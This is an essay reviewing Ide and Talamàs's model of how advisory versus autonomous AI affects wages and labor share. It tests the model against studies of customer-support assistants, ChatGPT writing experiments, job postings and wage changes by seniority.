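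The labor share can fall in this model even when wages rise. With five units of compute per person, for example, the improvement in the middle row raises the wage from 0.333 to 0.361 but cuts the labor share from about 14% to 9%. The improvement lets AI alone solve 71% of problems instead of 40%, which raises the rent on every machine.

### Measuring what people contribute

Researchers often measure the human contribution by comparing how well people and AI do together with how well AI does alone. In the appendix example, one kind of AI improvement raises hourly wages even though it nearly halves this gap, from 0.20 to 0.106.

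The gap is the share of all problems that need a person. But if AI goes first, people see only the problems it fails on, so the wage is the gap divided by AI's failure rate. This gives 0.20/0.60 = 0.333 and 0.106/0.294 = 0.361. The gap itself equals the wage only if the person and AI work on the same problem from the start.

Ide and Talamàs apply this argument to a 2025 experiment by Merali, in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, management and data-analysis tasks with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models did better on their own, but people did about equally well with any of the models, so the gap between a model alone and people using it was narrower for larger models. By this argument, the narrower gap doesn't by itself show that human work became less valuable.

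Ide and Talamàs also observe, without a full analysis, that the model has implications for what people should learn. With perfect integration, studying something AI already does better is pointless unless a person can become better at it than AI. With imperfect integration, studying it can still be worthwhile, because people have to solve on their own some of the problems referred to them.

An improvement in AI can also lower a person's wage while making further learning more valuable. In the bottom row of the table, the wage falls to 0.307, and AI fails on 31% of problems instead of 60%. If she then learns to solve an extra 1% of all problems, none of which AI can solve, her wage rises by about 0.033. Before AI improved, the same learning would have raised it by about 0.017.

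## Do the experiments on AI assistants support the model?

The two best-known studies of AI assistants found that less skilled people gained the most. This fits the model's prediction for AI that can only advise, but it would also fit its prediction for advanced autonomous AI. Neither study measured market wages. Newer data on junior pay and hiring look more like the effects of basic autonomous AI, although they can't show that autonomy is the reason.

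### Two studies of early assistants

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support representatives, most of them in the Philippines, at a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small businesses. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the representative could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare representatives who already had it with those who didn't. The main study was not a randomized experiment, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

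The assistant raised the number of customer issues that representatives resolved per hour by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The economists ranked representatives by their speed, resolution rate and customer ratings from before they got the assistant. The lowest-ranked fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with it. The top fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

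*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomized online experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including managers, marketers and grant writers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them signed up for ChatGPT between the tasks and could use it for the second. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced professionals graded the results without knowing who had access to ChatGPT.

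Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People with low grades on the first task got better grades on the second and finished sooner. People with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

### How well the co-pilot reading fits

Ide and Talamàs point out that both studies are about co-pilots. In their model, the least knowledgeable people benefit most from AI that can only give advice, so the results fit. But they warn that the same pattern may not hold for AI that does production work itself.

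The writing experiment fits the model's account of advice closely. In the model, someone who relies on AI as her solver succeeds as often as the AI does, regardless of how much she knows. Noy and Zhang found something similar: people who used ChatGPT got no better grades, on average, than ChatGPT's raw output. (By the argument in *The Turing Valley*, this doesn't by itself make human time worthless.)

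But the same finding makes "co-pilot" an awkward label. A third of the people in the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text. ChatGPT did most of the production work, and the person mainly passed the assignment along. Noy and Zhang say it isn't obvious whether this points to AI replacing people or helping them. They ask whether advertising will end up with one senior manager directing ChatGPT or with ten juniors writing prompts and editing its output. In the model's terms, AI is a co-worker in the first arrangement and a co-pilot in the second.

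In the customer-support study, by contrast, the assistant was clearly a co-pilot, but most of the gain came from speed. In the model, advice lets people solve problems they couldn't solve alone but doesn't change how long an opportunity takes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that chats became 8.5% shorter and that representatives handled more of them at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant. That share rose more for less skilled representatives, as the model would predict.

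*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved interactions with customers but not how well their problems were resolved. AI also disrupted the work of the best representatives. Together, the two customer-service studies suggest that an assistant can be useful without doing much of what a solver does in the model.

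People may also learn from the assistant, whereas the model holds each person's knowledge fixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during software outages, representatives who had used the assistant for several months still handled chats faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. If the effect is real, workers would keep part of the gain if they moved to an employer without AI.

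### From performance to pay

Neither study can show how AI affects wages, because in each, some people got AI while jobs, teams and the price of labor stayed roughly the same. The model's results come from changes in those things. Applying the model's formulas to the worked case with *h* = 1/2 shows how much this matters.

Suppose a trial gives people who work alone an AI adviser with *z*_AI = 0.425. Someone with knowledge 0.2 would go from solving 20% of her problems to solving 42.5%, while anyone who knows more than the AI would gain nothing. The trial would show that AI helps less skilled people most. Now suppose every firm can use the same system for production work as well. The wage of the person with knowledge 0.2 falls from 0.45 before AI to 0.33, while the wage of the most knowledgeable person, who gained nothing in the trial, rises from 1.58 to 2.00.

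Gains among the less skilled also don't show whether AI is autonomous. With *z*_AI = 0.85, a person who can solve nothing alone gets AI advice in both versions of the model and succeeds 85% of the time, so a study of her performance would find the same improvement in both. But she earns 0.85 if AI can only advise and 0.425 if it is autonomous, because autonomous AI's advice isn't free. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that advanced autonomous AI also serves as a co-pilot. The company built the customer-support assistant to be non-autonomous, and the pattern of gains adds no evidence of that.

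Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay and say their study was not designed to measure effects on wages or employment. Managers at the company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical representative's pay, so faster work may have raised earnings at first. But the managers also said companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. Noy and Zhang did not study wages either. Zhang told MIT News that policy would need to be very different depending on whether such tools raised the pay of low earners or high earners.

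Both studies also leave out the people whom the model calls solvers. The best customer-support representatives are still front-line staff, and the writers worked alone. The closest evidence on solvers comes from the customer-support study, where the assistant reduced customers' requests to speak to a manager by almost 25%, from a base of about 6% of chats. If actual escalations fell by the same proportion, and managers did nothing but handle them, each manager could cover a third more representatives. The true effect would be smaller, since managers in this industry also spend much of their time coaching. Still, if workers can ask advice-only AI before they ask a person, it could benefit the most knowledgeable people by letting each of them support more workers. The study didn't measure managers' pay or the size of their teams.

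### Job postings and the co-worker reading

Ide and Talamàs use job postings as evidence on AI co-workers. Berger, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Employer and Employee Responses to Generative AI*, found that generative AI complements high-level white-collar jobs and substitutes for low-level ones. *Mixed Signals* (2026), a Columbia Business School brief on the study, reports that weekly postings at the most exposed firms fell by as much as 18.9% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Postings for administrative and entry-level office jobs fell most, while demand for higher-level technical and managerial roles rose. Ide and Talamàs conclude that firms see current generative AI more as a basic co-worker than as a co-pilot.

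The model predicts that workers will move into problem solving if autonomous AI is basic, but not if it is advanced. The shift toward senior jobs matches the prediction for basic AI. However, firms that do a lot of research and development cut hiring at all levels, which the model doesn't predict.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the ChatGPT of late 2022 could draft text on request but couldn't take over an office job. The early fall in postings may therefore reflect what firms expected AI to do, or something unrelated to AI.

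A co-pilot could also reduce junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company in their study could handle the same number of support issues with 12% fewer hours of work. In the model, workers would spend the saved hours on new opportunities, because there is always more work to take on. A real company may not have enough extra customer questions to fill those hours, in which case it would hire fewer people even though its AI only advises workers.

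Another study should no longer count as evidence for the model. The February 2025 version of Ide and Talamàs's paper cited a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, of an AI tool that proposed new materials to scientists. It reported that top scientists gained most because they could pick out the promising suggestions, while less experienced researchers wasted resources on false positives. This almost exactly matched the model's prediction for basic autonomous AI. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data or findings and asked for the study to be withdrawn. The May 2025 version of Ide and Talamàs's paper no longer cites it.

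### Pay and hiring by seniority

The most direct evidence on wages comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), by two of Talamàs's colleagues at IESE and a co-author in Toulouse. They compare US occupations in knowledge-intensive industries before and after ChatGPT's release. They measure an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that language models can do or speed up, and mainly compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

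In official data for 2025, median hourly wages in the more exposed occupation had fallen 4.9% relative to the less exposed one, with no detectable change in employment. In data from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and job postings, starting wages had fallen 10.8% by mid-2026. The decline varied by level:

- 7.5% for junior positions, including those held by people over 40
- 3.2% for mid-level positions
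- no statistically significant decline for senior positions

Falling junior pay is hard to reconcile with the model's prediction for non-autonomous AI, under which the least knowledgeable gain. It fits the prediction for basic autonomous AI better, but only partly, because the most knowledgeable should then earn more, and Azar and colleagues find no such gain among senior staff. Their data can't settle whether the prediction holds, because the data exclude top executives and compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones. The relative fall of 7.5% could mean that junior pay fell or that it grew more slowly than it would have without AI.

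Their measure of exposure also doesn't distinguish between a task that AI can do alone and one that it helps a person do faster, so the results can't show whether the pressure on junior pay comes from AI co-workers or co-pilots.

Azar and colleagues suggest that employers gained power to hold wages down, a power they don't have in Ide and Talamàs's competitive model. The rate at which people in exposed occupations moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29%, and their decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. The data don't show why their outside options got worse. AI may have reduced demand for their work, employers may have become more selective, or people may have found it hard to move into less exposed jobs.

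The direction of the wage result is more reliable than its size. When Azar and colleagues drop the weights that make more and less exposed occupations comparable, the wage decline in the official data shrinks to about a quarter of the main estimate. Other researchers raised two rival explanations in 2026: exposed jobs are often suited to remote work, and industries and firms respond differently to changes in interest rates. The decline remains when Azar and colleagues control for both, though other shocks that hit exposed jobs after 2022 could still account for some of it.

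*How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025, updated October 2026), IESE's article about the study, suggests that AI's growing autonomy may be hurting junior staff. It also says that, according to Ide and Talamàs, senior employees always benefit from generative AI. But in their model, non-autonomous AI can lower even the highest wages, and people who know only slightly more than autonomous AI lose from it.

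Studies of hiring disagree, partly because some count employees and others count job postings. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use résumés covering 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. They classify a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised jobs for people to implement it. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment changed little. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note, found no reduction in job postings in the industries or firms that use AI more. They conclude that AI doesn't explain even a modest part of the national slowdown in postings.

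Both findings could be right. Liu and Webber count all postings and caution that particular groups of workers may still be affected. A firm that hires fewer juniors and more senior specialists could post as many jobs as before. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that would have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

Talamàs doesn't claim that the evidence confirms his model. After a June 2026 conference in Barcelona on the economics of AI, he told IESE that it was still too early to say how AI is affecting the labor market, particularly for junior workers. He said some studies find fewer juniors in occupations exposed to AI, while others find no significant difference between people who do and don't use AI. His reading seems fair, although the evidence on junior wages has since become more detailed.

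### What would separate co-pilots from co-workers

AI is now far more autonomous than the systems in the two assistant studies. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But firms don't necessarily let AI do everything it can do alone. Talamàs makes this point with self-driving cars, which have been technically viable for years but still aren't widely used. None of the studies above measures how much work AI completes without a person, so researchers can't tell how close the economy is to either version of the model.

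Company records could fill part of this gap if they showed who started each task, who finished it and when AI passed it to a person. A better test would be for a company to give some offices an AI system as an adviser and, in other offices, have the same system handle cases itself and pass the ones it couldn't solve to staff. Because the system would be the same, any difference in results would come from its autonomy rather than its knowledge.

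Even that experiment would show more about jobs and teams than about pay, because one company has little influence on market wages. To study pay, researchers would need to compare whole labor markets with different rules, such as states that let AI act alone in a profession and states that don't. This still wouldn't reproduce the model's non-autonomous case exactly because, as with a ban in only one country, AI's advice would probably not become free.

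The size of top specialists' teams may offer a clearer test, because the two versions of the model can predict opposite changes. In the worked case, the most knowledgeable person helps 8.5 workers before AI. With *z*_AI = 0.425, she supervises 3.5 AI workers if the AI is autonomous, but helps 10.4 human workers if it can only advise. With *z*_AI = 0.85, her team grows in both cases, to 13.3 if the AI is autonomous and 112 if it can only advise. Researchers would then also need to know whether its members are people or machines.
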